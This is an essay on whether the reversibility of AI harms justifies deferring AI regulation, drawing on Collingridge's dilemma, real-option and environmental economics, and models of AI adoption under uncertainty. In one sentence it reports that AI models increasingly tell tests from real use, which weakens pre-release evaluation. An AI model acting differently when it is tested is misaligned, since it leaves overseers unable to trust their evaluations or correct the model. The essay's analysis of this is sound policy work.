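# Does the reversibility of AI harms justify waiting to regulate?

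## What does it mean to defer AI governance, and when is a harm reversible?

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the current debate is about general-purpose AI, systems such as ChatGPT that can do many kinds of task, from writing code to answering medical questions. At least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts wrote or advised on. Governments have to decide what to require of the companies that make these systems, and when. One option is deferral, which means postponing new binding rules until there is better evidence of AI's effects, while existing law still applies.

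### The argument for deferral

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody yet knows what AI's effects on society will be.
2. The evidence will improve as time passes.
3. People can correct the harms that do appear.
4. Rules that governments write early are costly.
5. Governments should therefore wait before making new binding rules.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, and his co-authors made a version of this case in a 2017 paper for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre in Virginia. They compared AI with the commercial internet of the 1990s and recommended patience and "permissionless innovation", a policy of letting developers try new things without first asking a regulator. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *artificial intelligence and public policy*, states the third premise: problems, "if they develop at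 all, can be addressed later". It allows an exception to the presumption in favour of innovation when someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm.

An essay in Lawfare argues that early laws about a particular technology tend to be brittle because their drafters fit them to the models and uses of the day. Even wording meant to last can be hard to apply. The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", but courts have still struggled to apply it to AI. Early rules may also target the wrong danger. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried about passengers running out of oxygen at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the pressure vessels that exploded.

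The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Uncertainty alone is as good a reason for caution as for patience, and better evidence next year helps little if the damage done before then is permanent. Waiting looks attractive because it seems to keep every choice open, a benefit economists call option value, but it does so only as long as people can still undo what happens in the meantime.

### What deferral leaves in place

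Deferring AI governance still leaves room for a good deal of law. For example, a swindler who uses a chatbot is still guilty of fraud. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes Thierer's position as having government enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself through "soft law", meaning guidance and standards without legal force. A commentary on the website of the R Street Institute, the think tank where Thierer now works, sets his threshold for intervention at a concrete, near-term threat. Short of that, according to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, experiments go ahead and targeted law deals with specific abuses. Deferral mostly leaves out new duties that would apply before anyone is harmed, such as compulsory testing. Companies may take on such duties voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents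 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models.

A government can also defer rules it has already passed. The European Union adopted its AI Act and later postponed the start of the provisions on high-risk systems; the official text of *Article 7* now gives the dates 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Waiting can mean delaying regulation or delaying AI itself. When a government postpones rules, companies keep releasing AI systems and people keep adopting them. A moratorium on training or a later release date slows adoption and gives researchers and legislators more time. "Wait until we know more" can describe either policy, but if harm grows with use, delaying rules lengthens people's exposure while delaying AI shortens it. Some rules also don't slow AI down. A duty to report accidents, for example, need not delay any release. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser compare postponing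 rules to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up, and they argue that declining to act is itself a decision that affects society.

### Four conditions for reversing a harm

A harm is reversible if people can notice it, stop it and repair it at acceptable cost before it becomes permanent. A closely related idea appears in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes his definition of a decision that is easy to correct. If the decision turns out to be a mistake, people can discover this quickly and cheaply, and the mistake imposes only small costs, which they can remove quickly and at little expense. Applied to harms, this definition gives four conditions, all of which a harm must meet to count as reversible.

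Someone must detect the harm and trace it to its cause, which is harder than it sounds. Bengio and colleagues consider it well documented that criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but find little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Other effects have no obvious victim to complain. For instance, early evidence suggests that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, and a person whose judgement has slipped a little may never connect the change to the tools.

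A harm is reversible only if someone can stop its source. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, leave people less time to intervene before a failure does damage.

For a harm to be reversible, the damage must also be repairable, and switching off its source does not by itself repair it. Before the European Commission adds a use of AI to the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, it must consider how easily people could correct or reverse the outcome. A use can join the list only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, bars the Commission from treating an outcome that damages any of these as easily reversible.

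Finally, someone must have the power and the will to act in time. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, distinguishes knowing about a risk from controlling it. It describes control as a mix of technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A regulator may fully understand a problem but lack one or more of these. By the time it acts, companies and customers often have a stake in continuing as before.

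A harm is reversible only if it meets every condition, so judging each condition separately can make reversal seem more likely than it is. If each of the four conditions held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in about 41%. In practice the conditions are unlikely to be independent, since a regulator that lacks staff will probably be slow both to detect a harm and to act on it. The figure therefore only illustrates how quickly the probability falls as conditions are added.

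### Adoption, harm and knowledge

People who call AI reversible may mean several things. Adoption is reversible if users can scale a technology back once it proves harmful, but the harm may still be permanent. A chatbot's maker can withdraw it in a day, but nobody can restore a life lost through its advice. Harm can also be reversible when adoption is not. A benefits office could refund every payment that its software miscalculated and still be unable to return to the old procedure because it had dismissed the staff who knew it.

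General-purpose AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, according to Bengio and colleagues. Withdrawing a system does not take that information away from people who have already read it, nor does it take back a published training method. A government could therefore shut down every commercial chatbot in its territory without undoing past injuries or removing dangerous knowledge from circulation. Evidence that companies can withdraw products quickly supports only the claim that adoption is reversible, but the argument for deferral depends on harm being reversible.

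### Stocks, flows and response delay

The timing of a remedy matters because harm can build up like water in a bathtub. The water in the tub is a stock, and the tap and drain are flows that add to it and reduce it. The level rises as long as water enters faster than it leaves. If the tap adds 14 litres a minute and the drain removes 4, the tub gains 10 litres a minute. Halving the flow from the tap to 7 litres a minute slows the gain to 3 litres a minute, but the level still rises.

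Response delay is the time from the start of a harm to the moment when a remedy takes effect. It covers noticing the problem, deciding what to do and doing it. With steady flows, the amount that builds up meanwhile is:

build-up = (inflow − outflow) × response delay

If someone shuts the tap after 5 minutes, the tub holds 50 extra litres, which the drain clears in 12.5 minutes. After 10 minutes the tub is full. After 12 minutes, 20 litres are on the floor, where the drain cannot remove them. Whether a delay is tolerable thus depends on how fast the stock grows and how much room is left, and with a new technology we may not know how much room there is. The stocks that matter for AI include the number of offices that depend on a system and the number of copies of an open-weight model in circulation, which are very hard to remove.

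### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge argued that to control any technology, societies need to know that it has, or will have, harmful effects, and they need to be able to change it. His dilemma is that they tend not to meet both conditions at once. While a technology is young, people could change it easily but know too little about its consequences to justify doing so. But, in the words that Croy quotes, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

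Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Today those effects are plain, but changing the car means changing much else that has grown up around it, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment.

Advocates of deferral accept the first half of the dilemma, that regulators know too little early on, because their own argument starts there. They have to deny the second half, that a technology is too hard to control once its harms are known, and history gives them some support. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds the dilemma real but less disabling than its starkest versions imply. Advocates of pollution control often lose at first, but as emissions grow,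 the case for action becomes easier to win, and engineers show that cleaner methods work at moderate cost. Regulation caught up with dirty cars, for example, after manufacturers had already put millions of them on the road.

The article counts this as a success only if there are no sudden collapses or irreversible changes in nature along the way. AI may also differ from these cases, most of which involved known pollutants moving through known physical processes, even when the machine that emitted them was new. Regulators have had more difficulty with technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined, and with risks that depend heavily on how people and institutions respond. General-purpose AI fits both descriptions fairly well.

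The dilemma has weaknesses. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, trace it to assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and note that Collingridge never says precisely what counts as early or late. The line is especially blurred for AI because developers keep modifying models that hundreds of millions of people already use, so a system can be entrenched in use while its design is still immature.

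Collingridge argued that because prediction fails, societies should favour technologies that are easy to correct from the start. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists the features he saw as warnings of inflexibility: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Many small units leave more options open than a few large ones, but lose economies of scale. By these standards a chatbot's software is flexible, while the data centres behind it, for which AI companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, are much less so. The argument for deferral assumes that societies will be able to correct a technology when they need to. Collingridge did not recommend waiting, and wanted them to build in that ability in advance, even at some expense.

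Croy objects that this advice needs the very foresight that Collingridge declared impossible. Correctability costs money, and somebody has to judge how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew there would be anything to monitor. The objection applies equally to deferral. If AI's effects are unknown, then nobody knows that people will be able to correct them, so the first premise of the argument undermines the third. Croy responds by treating ignorance as a matter of degree, since the consequences of electric cars were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car had been in 1908. An advocate of deferral can respond in the same way, but only by arguing for reversibility one kind of harm at a time, because someone who claims not to know what the problems are cannot give a general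 assurance that they can wait.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of the timing problem the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage. Bengio and colleagues do not take a side on policy in their safety report.

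Collingridge feared that control would become difficult during the wait, whereas the evidence dilemma emphasizes the harm that people may suffer in the meantime, even if control stays easy. Rapid change makes the problem worse, because a careful study that takes two years may describe systems that few people still use. In the year before the report appeared, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from those that take a human programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour.

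The report's findings also cast doubt on whether evidence will improve with time. The evidence is now robust for some harms, including those from AI-generated media, but researchers still rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory to assess risks from future capabilities. Some kinds of evidence have become harder to obtain. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes pre-release testing less reliable, and developers have commercial reasons to withhold important information. Waiting improves the evidence only if someone is collecting the right data and has access to it.

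The other side of the dilemma is the danger of entrenching bad rules, which depends on how hard rules are to change. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reject the idea that governments have only one chance to regulate AI, since legislators can amend a law as they come to understand the problem better. They concede that this is difficult in practice, because agreement is hard to reach and institutions tend to favor stability over revision. Mistaken rules, like AI harms, can therefore take time to correct. The case for deferral is strongest when a mistaken rule would take longer to correct than the harm it was meant to prevent, and its damage would be harder to repair.

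## Why might it be reasonable to wait?

Advocates of waiting worry mainly about the damage that bad rules can do, though few claim that AI is harmless. Other industries offer some evidence of the harm from early or uncertain rules. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when waiting is worth the risk, mostly in connection with pollution and the loss of wild land.

### The regulatory real option

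In *The Value of Waiting* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, bases his argument on the real option, a concept from corporate finance. A real option is the right, without the obligation, to make an investment later. For example, an oil company with a lease on a field can drill today or wait to see where the price of oil goes. Because the company cannot get its money back once it has drilled, the right to wait has a value of its own. Rinehart quotes the economists Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan, who observed that firms usually choose between adopting a technology now and deciding later, rather than between adopting and rejecting it.

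Rinehart thinks regulators hold the same kind of right. They can use their authority now or keep it in reserve until they know more, so in his view they should count the loss of flexibility against a new rule. He therefore thinks that when the gap between technology and law widens, the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise. Most people treat technology's tendency to move faster than law, known as the "pacing problem", as a failure that governments should fix.

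Rinehart concedes that the regulator's option to wait creates uncertainty for companies. A firm that cannot tell which rules are coming may prefer a strict law to none, which is how he explains Meta's support for federal legislation on children's apps. He answers that badly drafted state laws could leave everyone worse off than the uncertainty does. That is a reasonable objection to a hurried patchwork of state laws but not to a careful federal statute, and Rinehart himself says that speculative risks should be handled at the federal level.

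The analogy has limits. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on when companies should adopt AI, repeats a warning from the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that a decision taken in stages is not automatically a real option. The holder needs a credible right to act later, a limit on the losses from waiting, and a real decision at the end. The oil company meets all three conditions because its lease guarantees the right to drill, it can lose no more than it paid, and the lease expires on a known date.

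A legislature that waits is in a weaker position than Rinehart's analogy suggests. It can still pass a law later, but companies and customers may resist more strongly once they depend on the technology. The losses in the meantime have no limit, and most fall on people who had no say in the decision to wait. The legislature also has no obligation to revisit the question unless it sets itself a date. The analogy fits best where the possible harms are modest and existing law already limits them.

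### The case against a precautionary default

Thierer first asks who should carry the burden of proof. Under the precautionary principle, as he defines it, governments restrict an innovation until its creators show that it will do no harm. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he argues for the opposite presumption, which he calls permissionless innovation in his Mercatus paper.

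His main reason is that the harm done by precaution is hard to see. The victims are visible when a regulator approves a dangerous product, but people who would have benefited from a useful product it blocked usually never find out. An essay in Communications of the ACM, written by people who also worked on the Mercatus paper, tries to estimate these losses. It attributes up to 15,000 deaths in the 1980s to the US Food and Drug Administration's slow approval of misoprostol, an ulcer drug. It also cites a Mercatus Center model in which a 5% regulatory delay to driverless cars leads to 15,500 additional road deaths, and a 25% delay to 112,400.

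The driverless-car figures depend on the assumption that the cars will be much safer than human drivers, which is one of the things that testing before release is meant to check. The reasoning behind the figures is still sound. Deaths that happen because a safer car came late matter as much as deaths caused by an unsafe car, so a fair comparison of waiting to regulate with regulating now has to count both.

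Thierer shares the worry that early rules will target the wrong danger, since only experience reveals some failures. In *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), an AEI interview, the regulation scholar Bronwyn Howell cites early rules that required a man with a flag to walk in front of each motor car. Lawmakers had runaway horses in mind, although a car was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians learned to watch for the man instead of the car, so they were unprepared when he disappeared. Howell fears that AI rules could create a similar false sense of security.

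She adds that compliance may cost so much that only the largest companies can afford it. This is a real danger with expensive duties such as outside audits. Legislators can exempt small developers, but then the rule does nothing about the harms those developers cause.

Early rules may also stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated and another 17% had been updated only once. The survey does not show how many of those rules were obsolete, since some rules, such as a ban on dumping poison in a river, may need no revision. But it does suggest that a government that adopts a poor AI rule will probably keep it for a long time. This inertia is also a problem for Rinehart, because if officials seldom return to a subject they have dealt with, they may also be slow to return to one they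 have put off.

### How much existing law covers

Rinehart counts more than 500 US federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, and also points to court cases and to powers to protect consumers and recall products. Thierer adds lawsuits for negligence and breach of contract. The essay in Communications of the ACM points out that specialised agencies also apply their ordinary rules to AI in their own fields, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical software and the Securities and Exchange Commission for automated trading.

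The number of documents is a poor measure of coverage, because many standards aren't binding and several rules may deal with the same problem. Most of these remedies also begin only after someone has been hurt. A lawsuit requires a victim who has noticed the injury, evidence of what caused it and a defendant who can pay. Lawsuits work fairly well when a medical device injures a patient, but much less well when millions of people each suffer a small harm.

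Howell finds the record so far reassuring, citing a Stanford count of 123 incidents of harm from AI in 2023, which she considers tiny compared with how often people used it. But such a count includes only incidents that someone noticed and reported. Systematic data are scarce even on AI fraud and blackmail, so the true figure could be far higher.

### Liability and medical implants

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) warns that even the prospect of regulation could delay the use of AI. As evidence that legal uncertainty discourages innovation, it cites a 35% fall in patents on medical implants. The draft of the study that found this fall, *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), puts it at 36%.

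Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed. Patients could no longer collect from Vitek, so they sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the polymer. Suits against DuPont rose from 17 in 1989 to 135 a year by 1994. In January 1993 DuPont announced a new supply policy in a letter to its customers, which Galasso and Luo reprint. In it, DuPont complained of "unpredictable and excessive costs of doing business" with implant makers. Implants were a small part of DuPont's sales, so it could give them up without much loss, but the implant makers could not easily do without polymers.

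Galasso and Luo sorted 46,645 US medical device patents, with application dates from 1985 to 1995, by type of technology. They then compared implants with other devices before and after 1990 (a difference-in-differences approach), using the other devices to estimate what would probably have happened to implants without the lawsuits. The researchers excluded jaw and breast implants, where the products themselves had failed, to measure the effect on the rest of the field. If implants had kept pace with other devices, each category of implant would have gained about 1.54 patents a year after 1990. The actual number was 0.56 lower, a difference of 36%. American firms cut back more than foreign firms, which could buy from suppliers abroad. This suggests that the shortage of materials caused the decline.

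This is careful evidence that legal uncertainty can suppress innovation, but it does not show that new regulation does so. DuPont feared lawsuits under ordinary liability law, the kind of law Thierer would rely on. Suppliers were reassured only after Congress passed a statute in 1998 exempting companies that merely provided materials from liability, and patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo describe their evidence on the recovery as illustrative, but it suggests that a clear rule can sometimes help an industry more than the absence of one.

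Lawsuits do not usually have this effect either. Galasso and Luo note that the two earlier large studies found more research or patenting, on average, where firms or doctors faced greater liability, partly because the risk of a lawsuit makes safer designs more valuable. Their later study of medical devices, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that litigation did not slow firms' patenting and appeared to lead them to develop safer products.

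Galasso and Luo suggest that what happened with implants could also happen in AI, because many AI start-ups may depend on a few large suppliers. A company that sells access to a general-purpose model could decide that medical customers are not worth the legal risk and cut them off, as DuPont did. The comparison is weaker for the companies that build the models, because those whose only business is AI cannot leave the field and rely on other products, as DuPont could when it dropped implants.

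### Apps after the GDPR

The other much-cited study concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. It reports that over a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect and that the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%.

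Most new apps fail, and developers can't tell in advance which will succeed. A law that discourages launches therefore prevents some successes along with the failures. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of launches. Using a model of the market, they estimate that in the long run consumers would lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided against launching one.

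The size of the effect is doubtful. The GDPR covers any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its developer is based, so there were few unaffected apps for comparison. Google was also clearing outdated and low-quality apps out of its store around that time. Apple's store, where developers faced the same law, had no comparable drop, so Google's cleanup probably caused some of the disappearances. The survey is better evidence that the law drove some apps away, though at a lower rate. The estimated loss to consumers also leaves out whatever they gained in privacy, which was the purpose of the law.

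The results apply best to small businesses that build products on other companies' AI models. Like app developers, they often work on thin margins and cannot spread the cost of a lawyer over many customers. This is much less true of the companies that train the largest models. A narrow duty, such as reporting accidents, would also cost far less to comply with than a general privacy law.

The study also measures the effects of the law, not the effects of passing it early. The Play Store already held 2.2 million apps in 2016, and many of the apps that disappeared were built before the rules applied. If the EU had waited another five years, developers might have had more existing apps to rewrite or abandon. Waiting can spare an industry a bad rule, but it may make adjusting harder if the rule is coming anyway.

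### Two irreversibilities

Economists first developed the idea of option value for irreversible decisions, such as flooding a valley to build a dam. Suppose the dam would be worth 20, and the wild valley will turn out to be worth either 0 or 30 with equal probability, an average of 15. A planner who must decide today builds the dam and expects to come out 5 ahead.

Now suppose the planner can wait for a study that will establish what the valley is worth. If it is worth 30, she leaves it alone, and if it is worth 0, she builds and gains 20. Ignoring the electricity lost during the study, her expected gain is 10, twice as much as before. The additional 5 is the value of keeping the choice open.

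The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out this principle in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on tasks that resist automation, uses Arrow and Fisher's term, "quasi-option value", and notes that standard expected-value calculations underweight it because they treat the decision as final.

In the dam example, the planner keeps her options open by avoiding the irreversible act. For AI, this principle can support either waiting or regulating, depending on which act is considered irreversible. Rinehart treats the new rule as the irreversible act, so keeping options open means not regulating. But if the irreversible act is releasing a model whose copies nobody can recall, the same principle favors restricting the release.

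Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998) that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility, which work in opposite directions. When a government makes power stations install equipment to clean their smoke, the money cannot be recovered even if the smoke proves harmless. Such sunk costs are a reason to wait for more information. But pollution can also do permanent damage, which society can avoid only by acting in time. A calculation that ignores the irreversibility of the spending overstates the case for early action, and one that ignores the irreversibility of the damage understates it.

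Pindyck describes earlier work by Charles Kolstad that shows how much depends on the balance between the permanence of pollution and the sunk cost of cutting it. In Kolstad's model, pollution never goes away, and people learn over time how harmful it is. If cutting pollution involves no sunk cost, then the faster people learn, the less they should pollute at the start, because they can pollute more later if it proves less harmful than feared but can't remove what they have already emitted. If part of the cost is sunk, the model gives no general answer about how faster learning should change early pollution.

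Sunk costs can matter a great deal. In one of his own models, Pindyck considers a policy that ends emissions for good at a cost nobody can recover, while the harm that each unit of pollution does drifts up and down unpredictably. Without uncertainty, society should act as soon as the benefit covers the cost. With uncertainty, it should hold out until the harm is γ/(γ − 1) times as high. If the harm has no upward or downward trend,

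γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2i/σ²)

where i is the yearly discount rate and σ measures how much the harm fluctuates from year to year. For illustration, a discount rate of 4% and a σ of 20% make γ equal to 2, so society should wait until the harm is twice as high as an ordinary calculation would require. With a σ of 10%, it should wait until the harm is about 1.4 times as high.

This is the strongest theoretical support for waiting, but the result depends on the policy being irreversible. Some AI rules come close to that, such as those that make companies rebuild their products. But a government could repeal a duty to report accidents, and companies would lose little more than the cost of the paperwork. The model also assumes that harm rises in proportion to the stock of pollution. In *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (2006), Pindyck writes that a possible tipping point, where damage suddenly becomes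 severe, favours earlier and stronger action, though he adds that it is hard to say how much.

The case for waiting also depends on how quickly we learn. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a text on computational economics, explains that in climate policy, waiting can be best when knowledge improves quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early action is best when knowledge improves slowly and a tipping point may be near. AI is closer to the second case, at least for harms that grow with capabilities, because capabilities change quickly and some evidence is becoming harder to obtain.

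### Why irreversibility alone settles little

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, defend a version of the view that governments should act early whenever a harm might be permanent. They argue that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which states should not put off preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty if delay may have irreversible consequences.

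Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has argued that irreversibility alone is not enough to justify precaution. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he observes that almost every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in only one direction. The important questions are how large the loss is and whether anything can make up for it. Sunstein accepts that it can be worth giving something up to keep an option open. But precautions can also cause irreversible losses, so a principle that forbids all such losses would forbid both acting and waiting.

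The evidence from implants illustrates his point. If inventors had merely postponed their work, one would expect patenting to rise above its normal path after the 1998 statute. It recovered but did not rise above that path. Some devices that patients might have had in the 1990s probably never appeared, or appeared years late, and the statute could not undo that loss.

Sunstein's argument largely doesn't apply to extinction, because nothing could make up for that loss. Thierer also makes an exception for extreme cases. He would reserve the strictest controls for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or directly threatening to life and limb, and he includes autonomous weapons in this group. He evidently doesn't mean to include every irreversible harm, many of which are ordinary, even though his "or" literally does, since he says that the vast majority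 of AI technologies are not like this. He disagrees with Druzin and colleagues about how much of AI belongs in the exception. Rinehart says that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. That could work only if the warning came early enough for someone to act on it.

### A worked example

Suppose a rule costs K = 10 and would prevent a harm of H = 40, and the regulator puts the probability that the harm is real at p = 0.3. The expected harm is 12, which is more than the rule costs, so a regulator who had to choose today between adopting the rule and rejecting it for good would adopt it.

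Now suppose that the truth will come out within a year, whether or not the rule is in force. If the regulator waits and the harm is real, a share f of the damage will by then be beyond repair, and the rule will take care of the rest. If the regulator acts now and the harm turns out not to be real, she repeals the rule and recovers a share r of its cost. The expected costs are:

acting now: K − (1 − p)rK = 10 − 7r

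waiting: p(K + fH) = 3 + 12f

Waiting is cheaper if f is below (1 − p)(1 − r)K/(pH).

| Share of the rule's cost that repeal recovers (r) | Expected cost of acting now | Waiting is cheaper if f is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 8.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 4.75 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 3 | never |

If repeal recovers none of a rule's cost, the regulator should wait even when half the damage would be permanent. This is the strongest version of Rinehart's case, because waiting is better even though the rule passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. The case for waiting weakens as the rule becomes easier to undo. If repeal recovers half the cost, waiting is better only when less than 29% of the damage would be permanent.

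Even a large harm does not automatically call for early action. Suppose the harm is a hundred times as large, at 4,000, but a hundred times less likely, at 0.3%. The expected harm is still 12, but with r = 0 the limit on f rises from 0.58 to 0.83, because the rule is now almost certain to prove unnecessary. A regulator should still act at once if the harm would be wholly permanent, as extinction would be, because f is then 1, which is above the limit.

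All of this assumes that we get an answer within the year. If the chance of that is only 50%, the limit falls from 0.58 to about 0.42 when r is 0, and from 0.29 to about 0.15 when r is 0.5.

If the regulator learns nothing during the year, it still puts the probability of harm at 0.3. Acting now costs 10, never adopting the rule costs 12, and waiting a year to adopt it costs 10 + 12f, where f is the share of the damage that is permanent. The only advantage of waiting is that the cost of the rule comes a year later, which saves about 0.5 at a discount rate of 5%. That saving justifies waiting only if f is less than 4%.

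Waiting can also change the regulator's decision even if she learns nothing new about whether the harm is real. If more than a sixth of the damage is already permanent by the end of the year, the harm that the rule could still prevent is worth less than 10 on average, so she would be right to drop a rule that was worth adopting a year earlier.

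## Does it matter how society learns about the harms?

The regulator in that example learned the truth within a year, whether or not the rule was in force. This is learning by waiting, where society finds out about harms over time through research and testing, without wider use. But some harms may only appear once many people use a technology. Society finds out about these through learning by doing, so a government that restricts use also limits the evidence it gets.

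Since 2023, economists have built several models of how fast a society should adopt AI when nobody yet knows how harmful it is. The economists' recommendations differ, mostly because they make different assumptions about how evidence about the harms arrives and whether people can stop using the technology once they have adopted it.

### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may one day turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. From then on, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capabilities. Sectors that can return to the old technology do so at once, and the others are stuck with the new one.

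Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely. Suppose the probability starts at 20% and a disaster, if there is going to be one, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a year without a disaster lowers the probability just as much if nobody uses the technology as if everyone does. They chose this assumption for simplicity, but they think it reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology has spread widely.

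A sector should adopt the new technology when

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − gₙ)]

O and N are the qualities of the old and the new technology, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector, so the left-hand side is the extra output from switching. The right-hand side is the expected loss from a disaster. μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the probability that the sector could not switch back. The term in square brackets is the cost of being stuck for good, which is the old technology's lost output plus the amount by which the damage, δ, exceeds what the new technology produces. The discount rate ρ and the growth rates gₒ and gₙ convert these yearly losses into a present value.

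If η is zero, the right-hand side is zero. A sector should then adopt the new technology as soon as it is more productive, however large or likely the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman keep η strictly between 0 and 1, so this is a limiting case, but it shows that their whole argument for caution depends on irreversibility.

For their main illustration, they assume that half the sectors could not switch back and that damage would be one to five times a sector's output. They set the initial probability of disaster at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to cover lesser harms as well. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new technology grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60.

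In a sector where the damage would be three times output, the new technology would produce about 13% more than the old one after 20 years at 2.6% growth, but the expected loss would still equal about 44% of the old technology's output. The sector should therefore wait until about year 35 to adopt. If it were certain it could switch back, the 13% gain would be reason enough to adopt then, at year 20.

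A better technology should spread more slowly if the damage would exceed what the technology produces. Damage grows along with capability, while a short delay matters little when the gains will keep growing for a long time. If the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

The 50% figure for irreversibility is a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. Putting other values of η into the same formula, with growth of 2.6%, gives these dates:

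| Probability that a sector cannot switch back (η) | First sector should adopt after | Last sector should adopt after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at once | at once |
| 1% | 1 year | 5 years |
| 10% | 6 years | 22 years |
| 50% | 18 years | 43 years |
| 100% | 25 years | 53 years |

A 10% chance that adoption can't be reversed is thus enough to put off full adoption for about two decades. Showing that AI adoption is mostly reversible doesn't by itself justify moving fast, at least if the possible damage is as large as Acemoglu and Lensman assume.

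The sectors that can switch back also do so instantly. We can extend the formula to a case where every sector can switch back, but only after a delay during which the damage continues. If the delay is one year, the last sector should adopt after about 6 years, and if it is five years, after about 19. So a slow response justifies caution even when every sector can eventually switch back.

### Taxes and sandboxes

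The adoption dates above are the best ones for society, but firms will adopt earlier if they bear only part of the damage. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrations, firms count only the square root of the damage, so a firm whose technology could do damage of 5 counts about 2.2. The last firms then adopt after about 31 years, rather than the 43 that would be best for society.

A government could correct this by taxing each sector for the expected damage that its firms ignore, but it would need detailed knowledge of every sector. A uniform tax is simpler, but it slows adoption everywhere and cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. That order matters when the most dangerous uses are also the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

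They therefore consider a "regulatory sandbox". Regulators usually use this term for a supervised trial of a new product, but in the model it means that sectors below a certain level of potential damage may use the technology freely, while the others may not use it until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that when firms ignore part of the damage, some sandbox is always better than no regulation. They do not prove this for every sandbox, and a badly chosen threshold or date could make things worse. The regulator needs at least a rough idea of which uses are most dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is realistic and point to the European Union's list of high-risk uses.

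Such a policy defers rules for most of the economy but imposes a strict one on the most dangerous uses from the start. Deferring all rules would let firms adopt those uses first and face restrictions later, which is the reverse of the policy the model supports.

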